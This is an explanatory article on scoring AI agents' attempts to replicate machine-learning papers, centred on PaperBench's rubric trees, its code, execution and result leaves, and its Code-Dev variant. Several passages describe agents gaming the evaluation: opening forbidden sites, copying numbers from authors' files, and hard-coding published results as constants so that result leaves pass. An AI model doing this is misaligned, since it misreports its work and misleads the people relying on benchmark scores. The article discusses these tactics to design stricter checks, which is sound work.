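# Scoring attempts to replicate machine-learning papers: rubric trees and partial credit

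## What is being scored

Replicating a machine-learning paper from scratch means reproducing its reported results with new code, written from the paper's text without using the original code. People have long done this to check published work, and AI developers now also set it as a task for AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own over many steps. Both people and agents usually get only part of a paper right, so scoring their attempts requires a rule for turning a partial replication into a number. OpenAI's *PaperBench*, released in April 2025, is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them) built around one such rule.

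### The work of replication

The replicator first reads the paper to find out what the authors did, which experiments support the paper's claims, and which settings the text gives or leaves out, such as learning rates, dataset splits and the number of training steps. The replicator then writes code to prepare the data, run the method and the rival methods that the paper compares it with, and measure the results. Running that code means installing software whose versions conflict, fetching datasets, fixing crashes and allocating limited time on GPUs, the processors that most machine-learning experiments need.

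Last, the replicator compares the new numbers with the published ones. They rarely match exactly, because training usually involves random choices and hardware differs, so someone must decide how close is close enough. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, settles this by fixing one target per paper before any agent starts. For a paper on adapting image-and-text models, the target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance.

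Missing code makes a paper much harder to reproduce. In the same benchmark, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, but no agent reproduced more than 15% of the papers without released code. The two groups contain different papers, so some of that gap may come from other differences between them. Many AI papers come without code, which the July 2026 guide to Hugging Face's community challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, gave as one reason for the challenge.

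### One attempt, from start to score

PaperBench always puts the agent in that harder position. Its 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had selected all of them for special presentation. In choosing papers for *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) excluded any that were purely theoretical, needed several machines for training, depended on closed models such as GPT-4, or needed new data from human participants. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help draw up the marking scheme for their own paper.

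The agent receives the paper as a PDF and as plain text, with an addendum that contains clarifications from the authors and lists the parts the agent may ignore. Experiments that appear only in an appendix do not count. The agent may search the web but may not open the authors' code or any other replication on a list of forbidden sites. OpenAI's team searched the agents' logs for those addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 runs, giving them a score of zero. The benchmark sets no limit on time or computing power, but in OpenAI's main experiments each agent had one NVIDIA A10 GPU, $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models and at most 12 hours.

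The rubric is also hidden, so that the agent cannot tailor its work to the graded items. The agent has to infer from the paper what a replication requires and which parts matter most. The instructions state that partial credit is available and that more important parts of the paper earn more credit.

The agent's submission is a code repository of at most one gigabyte. Its top level must contain a reproduction script, reproduce.sh, which starts everything needed to regenerate the results. When the agent's time is up, the scorer copies the submission to a fresh virtual machine with one A10 GPU and runs the script there. The run produces a log and any tables or plots the code generates.

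This second run exposes code that worked only because of some forgotten setting on the agent's own machine, and it keeps numbers the agent typed into a file by hand from being mistaken for numbers the code computed. A submission without the script can still earn credit for its code, but none for execution or results. OpenAI's team allowed the scripts 12 hours, but they finished in five and a half minutes on average, which suggests that the agents left most of the papers' heavy computation undone.

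Grading begins only after this. The rubric is a tree of everything that a complete replication of the paper requires. The top requirement is that the paper has been reproduced, and each level below splits the one above into more specific requirements. The judge, a person or a language model, directly grades only the requirements at the bottom, called leaves, which are narrow enough for a yes or no answer. PaperBench normally uses a language model, which reads the paper, one leaf and the relevant files, then returns a 1 or a 0. These marks are combined up the tree by weighted average into a single percentage, the Replication Score.

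The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, an average of 416 per paper. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves, the median 192 and the largest 1,963. Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At that pace, grading with the median rubric could take up to 48 hours. Grading by hand took tens of hours per paper in their trials, so they built an automatic judge, which cost about $66 per submission.

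### Three leaves for a strawberry

The instructions to the agent include a toy paper small enough to show the whole procedure. Its imaginary authors count the letter r in the word "strawberry" with a Python script and find three. The sample submission consists of two files. One, count.py, takes a word, counts its r's and writes the count to a table named output.csv. The other is the reproduction script, which installs Python and runs count.py on "strawberry". The judge then has three questions to answer:

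- For the code leaf: does the submission contain a Python script that counts the r's in "strawberry"?
- For the execution leaf: did the reproduction script actually run it?
- For the result leaf: does the output.csv that came out of the clean run give the number 3?

The sample submission passes all three leaves. If the agent had forgotten the line that calls count.py, the code leaf would still pass, because the script exists and is correct, but the other two would fail. Adding a ready-made output.csv with a 3 in it would not help, because the clean run would not have produced it. If the three leaves had equal weights (the toy example sets none), the faulty submission would score 33% without reproducing the paper's only finding.

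Or suppose count.py treats a double r as one letter. It runs without an error and writes a 2, so the execution leaf passes and the result leaf fails. The code leaf should also fail if the judge notices the mistake.

### Why not simply pass or fail?

A yes-or-no result for each paper can work well when humans do the replicating. Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, tried to reproduce 255 papers without their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, describes how Raff had enough successes and failures to test 26 features of the papers for a link with the outcome. A yes-or-no result carries about 0.95 bits of information when 64% of attempts succeed, close to the maximum of one bit. It carries 0.14 bits at a success rate of 2% and none at 0%.

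PaperBench in 2025 was at the bottom of that range. Starace and colleagues tested six models in their main experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%, and the other four averaged below 10%. The highest score for any single attempt in their paper-by-paper results was 68%, from o3-mini in a modified set-up that kept it from stopping early. If a pass had required replicating the whole paper, all of these attempts would have failed. Claude's 21.0% and o3-mini's 2.6% in the main experiment would both have been zero, and a developer who doubled an agent's score would have seen no change.

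Partial credit is meant to show differences between attempts. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric could consist only of leaves that check results, since replication means matching the results. They added leaves for code and execution so that an agent could get credit for progress towards a result, and so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

Agents have become much stronger since then, but they still rarely succeed completely on newer benchmarks. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), UniPat AI tested ten agent configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. It counts a task as fully reproduced when the score exceeds 90%. The best configuration fully reproduced 13 tasks, and on 71 tasks no configuration passed the threshold. Average partial scores ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. Counting only complete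 successes would hide most of this twofold difference in progress.

RECLAIM's results support the same conclusion, though Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. The four agents fully reproduced between 15% and 27% of the 33 papers that had released code but no trained model. They differed far more in how often they got at least a verified partial result, which ranged from 9 papers to 23.

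The failures also differed greatly in kind. Of 400 runs across the whole benchmark, 76 carried out the experiment faithfully but got results outside the tolerance, while 13 never launched an experiment. Pass-or-fail marking counts both groups as failures. That may be too harsh for some of the 76, because without a human replication on the same machines, nobody can tell an agent's error from ordinary variation between runs.

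Partial credit makes a score harder to interpret. "Reproduced" has a fairly plain meaning once someone has fixed the tolerance, but a percentage depends on what the rubric contains and which leaves the scorer chose to count. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, listed a PaperBench score of 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max. According to a note to the table, the test ran in Code-Dev mode, a cheaper variant of PaperBench that grades only the code leaves and runs nothing. The 93.0 therefore measures how much of the required code a judge accepted on reading it, not whether that code would have produced the papers' results. Even next to the 21.0% of the year before, it doesn't show that the benchmark is nearly solved.

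The same gap between full-benchmark and Code-Dev scores was there from the start. With the same set-up, o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on Code-Dev. The best human attempts on three of the papers scored 41.4%, close to o1's Code-Dev score, but they were graded under full scoring. Even within the full benchmark, a score of 40% can mean different things. One submission might reach 40% by containing plausible code for most of the experiments but running almost none of it, and another by fully reproducing one of the paper's main findings without attempting the others.

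## Breaking a paper into requirements that can be graded

Whoever writes the rubric decides much of what a score means before any agent starts work. PaperBench began each rubric by deciding which parts of the paper count.

### Setting the scope

Starace and colleagues exclude an experiment that appears only in the appendix, even if the main text refers to it. But if the main text describes an experiment and the appendix holds the prompt or long formula it needs, the experiment still counts, and the replicator has to look up those details.

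This rule is easy to apply, but it makes the score depend on the paper's layout. Conferences limit the length of the main text, so authors sometimes move an important experiment to an appendix, where it isn't scored. A replication may therefore get a perfect score without testing all of the paper's evidence.

Next, the writers name the paper's core contributions, and in the general design each one gets its own branch. In the published excerpt from the rubric for one reinforcement-learning paper, the first branches are instead stages of work, one for setting up datasets and environments and another for implementing the methods. Subtotals show which findings a submission reproduced if the branches are contributions, and how far the work got across the whole paper if they are stages.

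### Dividing, reviewing and recording

Two research engineers draft each rubric and divide it until a grader can check every leaf within the 15-minute limit. Meeting a requirement can take far longer. An agent may need to train a model for hours to satisfy a leaf that a grader can check by reading one line of a log.

The draft then goes through several rounds of internal review before the paper's author sees it. The author, who works under a formal agreement with OpenAI, checks that the requirements are correct and answers questions about the methods and results, often over several more rounds. Authors can settle points that outside readers can't, such as which of two readings of a sentence matches the experiment they ran. They also have their own view of what matters most in their work, and Starace and colleagues accept that the same paper could have many different rubrics that are "no less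 valid".

The author's clarifications go into an addendum that the agent receives. For some papers, the writers also prepare a second addendum of reference information for grading, which only the judge sees.

### One branch from top to bottom

The published excerpt comes from the rubric for *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, or FRE. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from numerical rewards. The FRE method trains an encoder, a network that turns examples of a task's rewards into a compact description of the task, so that one trained program can take on new tasks without further training. The rubric has 437 leaves, with 199 broader requirements above them. One path through it runs as follows:

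1. The submission reproduces the paper.
2. It implements the necessary methods.
3. It implements the FRE model architecture.
4. It implements the encoder-decoder network.
5. It implements the encoder.
6. The encoder sorts each reward into one of 32 bins, by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

Only the last of these is a leaf. A grader could hardly give a yes or no to "it implements the necessary methods" without working out what the methods are. The leaf specifies the method, so a grader can check it against a few lines of code. For example, a rescaled reward of 0.40 becomes 12.8 and then 12.

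Even a leaf this precise is ambiguous when the rescaled reward is exactly 1. The formula gives 32, but 32 bins numbered from 0 end at 31. Code that follows the formula exactly can therefore produce 33 different values, while code that caps the result at 31 keeps the 32 bins but departs slightly from the formula. A sensible judge would probably pass both.

### When the leaves do not add up to the paper

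The judge never grades the five broader requirements on that path. Instead, PaperBench assumes that a submission that meets all the children of a requirement also meets the requirement itself. Applied at every level, this assumption means that a submission that passes every leaf has reproduced the paper.

The assumption fails wherever the rubric's writers have left out a child. Suppose the encoder's branch had leaves for the 32 bins and the size of the network, but none requiring the encoder to receive the situations in which the rewards occurred. A submission that gave the encoder only the rewards would get full marks for the branch, even though the encoder would have no information about what the task rewards and so couldn't describe it. Leaves elsewhere in the tree that check the final results might reveal the mistake, but the encoder's subtotal would still be wrong.

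If a rubric omits a necessary leaf, submissions lose no points for failing that requirement, so flawed submissions tend to score too high. An unnecessary leaf tends to lower scores, because a correct replication can fail it. A sound branch therefore needs children that are each necessary and together sufficient.

Necessity is the easier of the two to check, because a reviewer can take one item at a time. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that human annotators did this for a related benchmark that sets agents whole research tasks. They checked that each item was necessary for a valid investigation, clear enough to evaluate from the agent's output, and distinct from the other items. A rubric could pass all of these checks and still omit something important.

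To find the gaps in a rubric, someone has to look at a finished piece of work. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) automates this for rubrics that grade chatbot answers. One model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion. A second model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists what is missing, and these omissions become new criteria. Doing the same for a replication rubric would mean building a submission that passes every leaf, which could take days or weeks. The original authors' code can't simply be used instead, because Starace and colleagues found that it was often incomplete or had bugs, and they did not expect it to earn a perfect score.

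### How finely to cut

PaperBench's rubric for *Stochastic Interpolants with Data-Dependent Couplings*, a paper on generative models, has 69 leaves. Its rubric for *Challenges in Training PINNs*, which studies neural networks that learn to solve physical equations, has 1,963. At 15 minutes a leaf, a grader would need up to 17 hours for the first and 491 hours for the second.

This difference comes partly from the papers and partly from how the rubric writers divided the work into leaves. In the PINN rubric, 1,815 leaves concern whether some part of the work ran, which suggests that many of them cover a single run or setting. The rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?*, a paper on language models, has one execution leaf that covers every combination of model, dataset and training method in one of the paper's tables. Its writers could have made each combination a separate leaf. Either choice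 is compatible with the 15-minute rule, since an expert can quickly check a whole table of completed runs if the log is clear.

Small leaves are easier to grade and show more of a submission's partial progress, but the judge has to make more decisions and the author has to review more text. They can also change how much each part of the paper counts toward the score, depending on the weights. RECLAIM's single target per paper is much quicker to write and check, but it gives little detail about where an attempt went wrong.

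The right size also depends on the judge. Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable judges will handle coarser requirements, and they tried coarser requirements in a small experiment. They cut the tree at a chosen depth and merged everything below each cut into one long requirement. The judge then gave each merged requirement a score anywhere from 0 to 1, instead of passing or failing each leaf. With the cut at depth 3, grading cost about a tenth as much, and the total stayed close to the score from the full tree.

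This result comes from one submission, an attempt at a paper called *RICE*, whose rubric has 361 leaves. Merged grading worked poorly in some other cases. The comparison covered only the total score, so the judge may have been too generous on some branches and too harsh on others. Merging also removes the list of passed and failed leaves, which a developer would need to see what went wrong.

Tkachenko and colleagues argue for using as few criteria as necessary and dropping any that every current model would pass. Dropping them makes sense when the aim is to rank models, because they don't affect the ranking. It suits replication less well, because if the score is meant to show how much of a paper a submission has reproduced, the rubric should include the easy parts too.

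### Common faults in leaves

Tkachenko and colleagues also say that each criterion should have a clear condition for passing, test only one thing, and make sense without other documents or criteria. PaperBench doesn't follow all of this advice. One of its sample requirements is that the submission trains a model with the settings in a numbered section of the paper, so the judge needs the paper to grade it. The judge can still grade such a leaf because it receives the paper, the requirements above the leaf and the ones that come before it.

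Compound leaves, which combine several requirements, are harder to justify. One leaf in the FRE excerpt requires both an encoder-decoder network and a policy, the part of the program that chooses actions. A submission with a perfect network but no policy fails that leaf. The next branch grades the network again, so a submission without a network would be penalized twice.

Splitting a compound leaf isn't always right. One result leaf for *What Will My Model Forget?* requires that removing a term from the method lowers its average accuracy score in every set-up tested. A single exception fails the leaf because the claim is that the pattern holds in every set-up. If each set-up had its own leaf, a submission whose results contradicted the claim in one of them would still get most of the credit.

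If a leaf is vague, each judge has to decide which details matter, and two judges could reasonably disagree about the same code. For example, "It implements the FRE model architecture" is too vague for a leaf, but it works as a heading for more specific requirements.

**Over-splitting** can turn a requirement about what the code does into one about how the programmer wrote it. Suppose the 32-bin leaf were split into separate leaves for rescaling the reward, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A programmer who looked up each reward in a table of bin edges would get the same bins but fail at least one of the three leaves. The split would also give three passes for one small step to anyone who wrote the formula in a single line.

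**Requirements that the paper never states** are the most unfair to the replicator, who can't see the rubric. They can get into the rubric when its writer takes a setting from the official code that the text doesn't mention. PaperBench's addendum covers the ones that somebody notices. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), whose benchmark scores agents on a whole research project derived from a paper, is more systematic. Each entry in its hidden reference lists the supporting evidence in the paper and the matching place in the official code. A requirement that a rubric writer can find only in the code should go into the addendum or come out of the rubric.

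### Letting models write the draft

Each PaperBench rubric, with its addendum, took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to the standard they wanted. These difficulties limit how many papers a benchmark can include and make model-written rubrics attractive.

In early trials in 2025, models such as o1 were very good at explaining and summarising papers, but they couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after a lot of work on the prompts. Their rubrics were also hard to check because they were so complex.

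Newer results on replication are better. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models, each with four ways of generating a rubric. They turned the rubrics into checklists and compared them with reference rubrics on wording and on the scores they gave. The best method came close to the human baseline on scores, but extra help for the models improved the wording match much less. The model-written rubrics were often too fine-grained, leaned towards high scores and adapted less well to each paper's field. Because the study used checklists, it offers less evidence about whether models can build a good rubric tree.

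A bias towards high scores is a serious fault in a benchmark meant to measure what agents can't yet do. One possible cause is that models add many easy items when they write rubrics. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, compared model-written rubrics with rubrics written separately by the software's maintainers. The models' rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria. But only 59.8% of the models' 361 criteria appeared in the maintainers' rubrics, and 76 of the 137 that were absent were routine or defensive checks. Such checks are not necessarily wrong, and when experts later reviewed the models' rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of. But many routine checks can keep a percentage score high even when an agent fails the few hard ones.

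The choice of model also affects how finely a rubric divides the work. In *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026), a study of rebuilding interactive systems from their published descriptions, Claude Code and Gemini wrote rubrics for the same 20 systems from the same prompt. Claude Code averaged 35.1 tests per system and Gemini averaged 10.25. Even rubrics from one generator with the same instructions can score the same work differently. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three independently generated rubrics for each coding task. The rubrics averaged about 10.4 criteria each time, but the scores of individual pieces of code varied four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. A benchmark that uses model-written rubrics therefore needs to grade every agent with the same version of each rubric.

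Evidence from outside replication is less encouraging than Hong and colleagues' result. In *RubricBench* (2026), language models judged which of two answers to a general question was better. Their accuracy was in the high 50s (percent) in the best set-ups with model-written rubrics, and about 85% with human-written ones. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, later improved the model-written rubrics by drawing on older human-written ones, but closed only 22% of the gap in their own tests.

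In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit answers to 105 health questions until they met every criterion in a model-written rubric, then graded the edited answers with rubrics written by experts. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the answers gained 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. With rubrics from two other models, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers instead made the answers fail the model-written rubrics, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed. The model-written rubrics were much better at detecting damage than improvement. It is far from certain that the same holds for replication, since a health answer is far shorter and simpler than a code repository. If it does, model-written rubrics could catch a broken submission but would be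 a poor guide to how close a good one is to complete.

For now, it is safer to have a model write the draft and people who know the field correct it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to existing scientific papers. Scientists first described in their own words what a successful follow-up would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned these descriptions into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits across the 15 tasks. That is seven or eight edits per task, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the scientists read them quickly.

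For *ResearchFlow-Eval*, a domain researcher approved the rubrics before any system ran, so nobody could adjust a requirement after seeing which agents failed it. *SA-Bench* (2026) includes the text of each claim before and after review, along with the reviewer's reasons, which helps outsiders judge the review.

Rubrics drafted by models still need a lot of human revision. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, used two models to draft its rubric trees, and six people then spent about 150 hours revising them. They tested the trees by making two to four solutions of varying completeness for each of 30 tasks and checking whether the scores matched the intended completeness. This exposed problems in the rubrics, which they fixed before grading any agents. The same test would suit a replication rubric. Unlike Tkachenko and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a perfect submission.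 A few partial ones would be enough, as long as someone who knows the paper has judged how complete each one is.

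## Separating code, execution and results

The rubric writer must decide both what a leaf requires and what counts as evidence that a submission meets it. Correct-looking code, a log of that code running and a table of numbers close to the paper's are different kinds of evidence, and an attempt can easily supply one without the others. PaperBench therefore gives every leaf one of three types, and the judge reads different files for each type.

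### What the judge reads

Starace and colleagues illustrate the types with requirements from *What Will My Model Forget?*, a paper on predicting which examples a language model will start to get wrong after an update meant to fix other mistakes.

- A **code leaf** passes if the source code appears to contain a correct implementation. One such leaf requires code that has a model called BART0-Large answer the test questions in a dataset called P3, marks the answers by exact match, and builds two new datasets from the marks.
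- An **execution leaf** passes if something specific happened when the reproduction script ran. In the example, the script must have tested the forecasting method without its "frequency prior" on every combination in one of the paper's tables and recorded the F1 scores. (F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.)
- A **result leaf** passes if the output agrees with the paper. Here the recorded F1 scores must show that removing the frequency prior lowers the average in every set-up.

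| What the judge sees | Code leaf | Execution leaf | Result leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| READMEs and documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| Reproduction script | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the clean run | no | yes | yes |
| Files made during the clean run | no | no | yes |

The judge doesn't see the log when grading a code leaf, so a correct program can pass even if it crashed in the clean run. For an execution leaf, the judge needs both the log and the source code, because a line such as "evaluation finished" is hard to interpret without the code that printed it.

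For result leaves, the judge sees only plain-text files likely to hold tables of numbers, such as CSV or JSON, and only if they were last modified after the reproduction script started. This also excludes some legitimate results. If an agent trained a model properly for six hours and saved its accuracy in the repository, that file gets no credit on a result leaf unless the script produces it again. A curve that the script saves only as an image would also be excluded.

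A timestamp proves when a program wrote a file, but not how it got the numbers. Suppose the reproduction script calls a Python file that contains the paper's results as constants and writes them to a new table. The values match the paper's, and the judge of the result leaf never sees the Python file. The code leaves should fail because the method is missing, but in PaperBench a failed code leaf doesn't cancel the credit from a result leaf.

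Other benchmarks are stricter about this. In RECLAIM, by Salunkhe and colleagues, the model that audits each run traces every reported number to the execution that produced it, and the whole score is set to zero if a number is a constant in the code or copied from the paper. *Scientist World* (2026) classifies both hard-coded paper values and stand-in models fitted to the published data as fabrication in its instructions to reproducing agents.

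### Grading results alone

Starace and colleagues wanted to give partial credit, and results are the hardest part to achieve, so they did not use result leaves alone, even though such a rubric would fit the definition of replication.

A matching number counts as a replication only if the paper's method produced it. Of the 400 runs that Salunkhe and colleagues analysed, 46 failed mainly because the agent ran the wrong experiment, and 9 mainly because it repeated a number from the authors' files. A scorer who grades only results therefore still has to check where they came from. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow that keeps an agent's outputs separate from the files supplied with the paper, and *PAPERBENCHX* requires evidence that someone else can replay. These checks cover part of what a rubric's code and execution leaves would otherwise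 cover.

The worry about partial credit was well founded for PaperBench in 2025, when no agent averaged more than 1.4% on result leaves, but in other settings result scores can separate good attempts from poor ones. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, tested an agent on 20 medical papers based on a large US cancer registry. They broke the papers' findings into 2,190 small claims, so that a finding about the mean, median and range of patients' ages at diagnosis became three claims. They graded each claim on its result, after checking the method. The agent reproduced 77.4% of all the claims, and the share for individual papers ranged from 53% to 99.5%.

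The difference probably comes from how much a paper's results depend on one another. Most of the cancer papers' claims are statistics computed from existing records, and a mistake in one often leaves the others intact. In a machine-learning paper, a single number may depend on the dataset, the method and days of training, and one bug in the method can spoil every result. PaperBench has an average of 28 result leaves per paper, which would be enough for a graded score if agents could reach them. As agents improve, code and execution leaves are less needed for intermediate credit.

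Scoring code separately from results also helps explain failures. Liu and colleagues looked for the reason their agent failed to reproduce each of 420 claims. They attributed 251 failures to data problems, mostly records that were no longer available. They attributed another 47 to papers that didn't fully specify the analysis, and only 48 to the agent's own errors. A score based on results alone counts all 420 against the agent, whereas a code leaf could have given it credit for correctly analysing records that had since changed.

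### Grading code alone

The opposite design has only code leaves. Starace and colleagues point out that this would work as well in principle, because truly correct code would run and produce the expected results. But they object that nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

Their own test of the judge, which compared its marks with human marks on partial replications of five papers, supports them. With o3-mini as the judge, agreement, measured as F1, was 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. Random marking would have scored about 0.46 on each. The judge was therefore least reliable on code leaves, the type that a code-only rubric depends on. The human graders could also have misread the code, so the 0.72 measures the judge's agreement with them rather than whether the code was correct.

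*Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) presents a system for writing code from papers. One PaperBench leaf, for example, requires the submission to load "frozen pretrained features", the internal representations of a network that has already finished training. The system called model.feature_extractor() when the correct call was model.fc(), so the submission failed that leaf. A less careful judge could have passed the code because the function's name sounds right.

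Running the code exposes some faults that are almost impossible to spot by reading it. Two packages may need incompatible versions of a third, a dataset's columns may have changed since the paper came out, or training may run out of memory after an hour. In physics, *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) grades code and numerical output separately. The best agent scored 43% on code and 21% on the accuracy of its data.

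*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) also scores the code separately from its results. Raters score generated code from 1 to 10 for fidelity to the paper's method, and another measure gives the gap between its performance and that of the official code. If the generated code doesn't run, its performance counts as 0. A faithful program with a single typing error that stops it from running can therefore score well for fidelity but very badly on the performance gap.

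The principle itself also has a weakness, because correct code produces the published results only if those results were sound. If they came from a lucky run or a bug in the original code, a faithful replication will pass the code and execution leaves and fail the result leaf. That pattern is useful to see because it could mean that the paper is wrong, but it could equally mean that the judge missed a bug in the submission, and the marks alone aren't enough to tell which.

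PaperBench's trees make such patterns harder to trace than necessary. Within a branch, later requirements depend on earlier ones, so the leaves for results come after those for the code that produces them. But the tree doesn't record which earlier leaves a given result depends on. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could add these links.

### How many leaves of each type

Across its 20 papers, PaperBench has 3,674 code leaves (44%), 4,076 execution leaves (49%) and 566 result leaves (7%). Individual rubrics have very different proportions.

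| Paper | Code | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenges in Training PINNs* | 126 | 1,815 | 22 |
| *What Will My Model Forget?* | 872 | 28 | 21 |
| The FRE paper on reinforcement learning | 306 | 124 | 7 |
| *Bridging Data Gaps in Diffusion Models* | 55 | 46 | 71 |
| *Stochastic Interpolants* | 58 | 7 | 4 |
| **All 20 papers** | **3,674** | **4,076** | **566** |

The PINN paper contains 45% of all execution leaves. Without it, code would be the most common type, at 56% of leaves, followed by execution at 36% and result at 9%. *Bridging Data Gaps in Diffusion Models* is the only paper in which result leaves are the most common type.

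PaperBench averages its scores by paper, so the PINN rubric, with 1,963 leaves, affects the final average no more than the *Stochastic Interpolants* rubric, with 69. It is therefore fairer to calculate the shares within each paper and then average them, which gives 53% code, 33% execution and 14% result.

These figures only count leaves, and each leaf's influence on the score depends on the weights above it in the tree. A thousand execution leaves in one lightly weighted branch may matter less than a single result leaf near the top. The share of the score that rests on code therefore has to be calculated from the weights.

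### Writing a result leaf

A result leaf can require a number or a pattern. The strawberry paper calls for an exact number, 3, because counting letters involves no chance. The frequency-prior leaf calls for a pattern, so any F1 scores satisfy it as long as they fall when the term is removed.

For results that vary, Starace and colleagues tell agents to match the paper's "general trends" within a "reasonable margin of error", but they don't specify the margin. Unless the leaf or the addendum supplies one, the judge has to decide whether an accuracy of 76% matches a published 79%. *Scientist World* doesn't require exact numbers either, provided the agent implements the real method and shows that it works as the paper claims.

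Liu and colleagues use a fixed rule instead. A number counts as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published value, and as close if it is outside that range but within 10%. Claims in words either pass or fail. Only 76 of the 2,190 claims counted as close, so moving the limit from 5% to 10% would have raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points.

The width of a percentage margin can depend on how a paper reports its result. RECLAIM sets its own tolerance, but its target accuracy of 79.42% can illustrate the problem. A 5% margin on that figure is about 4 points, so any accuracy from 75.4% to 83.4% would pass. If the paper had reported the same result as an error rate of 20.58%, a 5% margin would be about 1 point, and only accuracies from 78.4% to 80.4% would pass. A percentage margin doesn't work at all if the published value is zero.

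A margin can also hide a reversed finding. Suppose a paper reports 79.4% accuracy for its new method and 78% for an older rival, and a submission gets 76% and 80%. Both numbers are within 5% of the published ones, yet the new method now scores lower than the older one. A leaf that checks which method scores higher would catch this. But that leaf alone would also pass a submission that got 50% and 45%, so a rubric for a paper that claims both high accuracy and an improvement needs leaves for both.

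Patterns are easier than numbers to match by luck. If a bug in the submission stopped the frequency prior from having any effect, chance would decide whether each average went up or down. One comparison would come out right about half the time, but six independent comparisons would all come out right only about once in 64 attempts. This is a good reason to require the pattern in every set-up.

The tolerance also has to allow for **random seeds**, the starting values that determine a program's random choices. For example, if a paper reports the average accuracy of five runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between a replicator's single run of perfect code and the published average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.1 points. Assuming a normal distribution, a tolerance of 1 point would fail 36% of perfect replications, and a tolerance of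 2 points would fail 7%. If the replicator also averaged five runs, the 1-point tolerance would fail only 11%, but the replication would need five times as much computing.

A rubric writer can deal with this by making the number of seeds an execution leaf and basing the result leaf's tolerance on the variation the paper reports. When a paper reports none, as many do, the writer must either run a trusted implementation repeatedly to measure how much the result varies or accept that some failures will be bad luck, as some of RECLAIM's 76 faithful but off-target runs may have been.

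### Code-Dev

Code-Dev drops the execution and result leaves, so agents don't need a GPU and grading costs about 85% less, $10 per paper instead of $66.

Grading costs less than running the agent, however. Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 at each of the 20 papers cost a total of $8,000 in model fees. They expected Code-Dev to cost about half as much because the agent doesn't run experiments. With grading included, the total falls 55%, from $9,320 to $4,200, not counting savings on GPUs.

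The saving would be easy to accept if Code-Dev scores predicted full scores. For o1 in 2025, the correlation between the two was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. With scores written as fractions, the best-fitting line was:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

A Code-Dev score of 40% therefore predicts a full score of 23%. For o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line predicts 24.5%, and o1's actual full average is 24.4%. A line fitted in the standard way always passes through the averages of its own data, so this match is not evidence that the line predicts well.

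Code-Dev scores are a poor predictor of the full score for a single paper. With a correlation of 0.48, differences in Code-Dev scores account for only 23% of the variance in full scores (0.48² = 0.23). With the same agent set-up, o1's full scores ranged from 10% to 47% across the 20 papers, with a standard deviation of 11 points. If the correlation describes those 20 papers, knowing a paper's Code-Dev score would reduce the typical error of a guess from 11 points to about 10. A full score predicted to be 23% could then easily be 5% or 40%. The correlation itself would also be very uncertain with so few papers (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.76).

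A figure as low as 0.48 is a little surprising, since o1 earned most of its full score from code leaves, which count toward both scores. It is low partly because the two scores come from separate attempts, and o1's attempts at the same paper varied a lot. Its three full scores on the PINN paper were 0%, 21% and 29%. How much code counts toward the full score also differs from paper to paper.

The formula describes one agent, so it can't show whether agents would rank in the same order on Code-Dev and the full benchmark. An agent that writes plausible code quickly and never tests it could come first on Code-Dev and do badly once the scorer runs its script.

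The formula also doesn't extend to high scores. It predicts a full score of 50% for a Code-Dev score of 100%, but a submission that passes every leaf gets 100% on both versions. The formula fits an agent that rarely got its code to run properly. It would give 47% for the 93.0 that Qwen reported for Qwen3.8-Max, but the true full score could be far higher if the newer model is better than o1 at running and fixing its own code.

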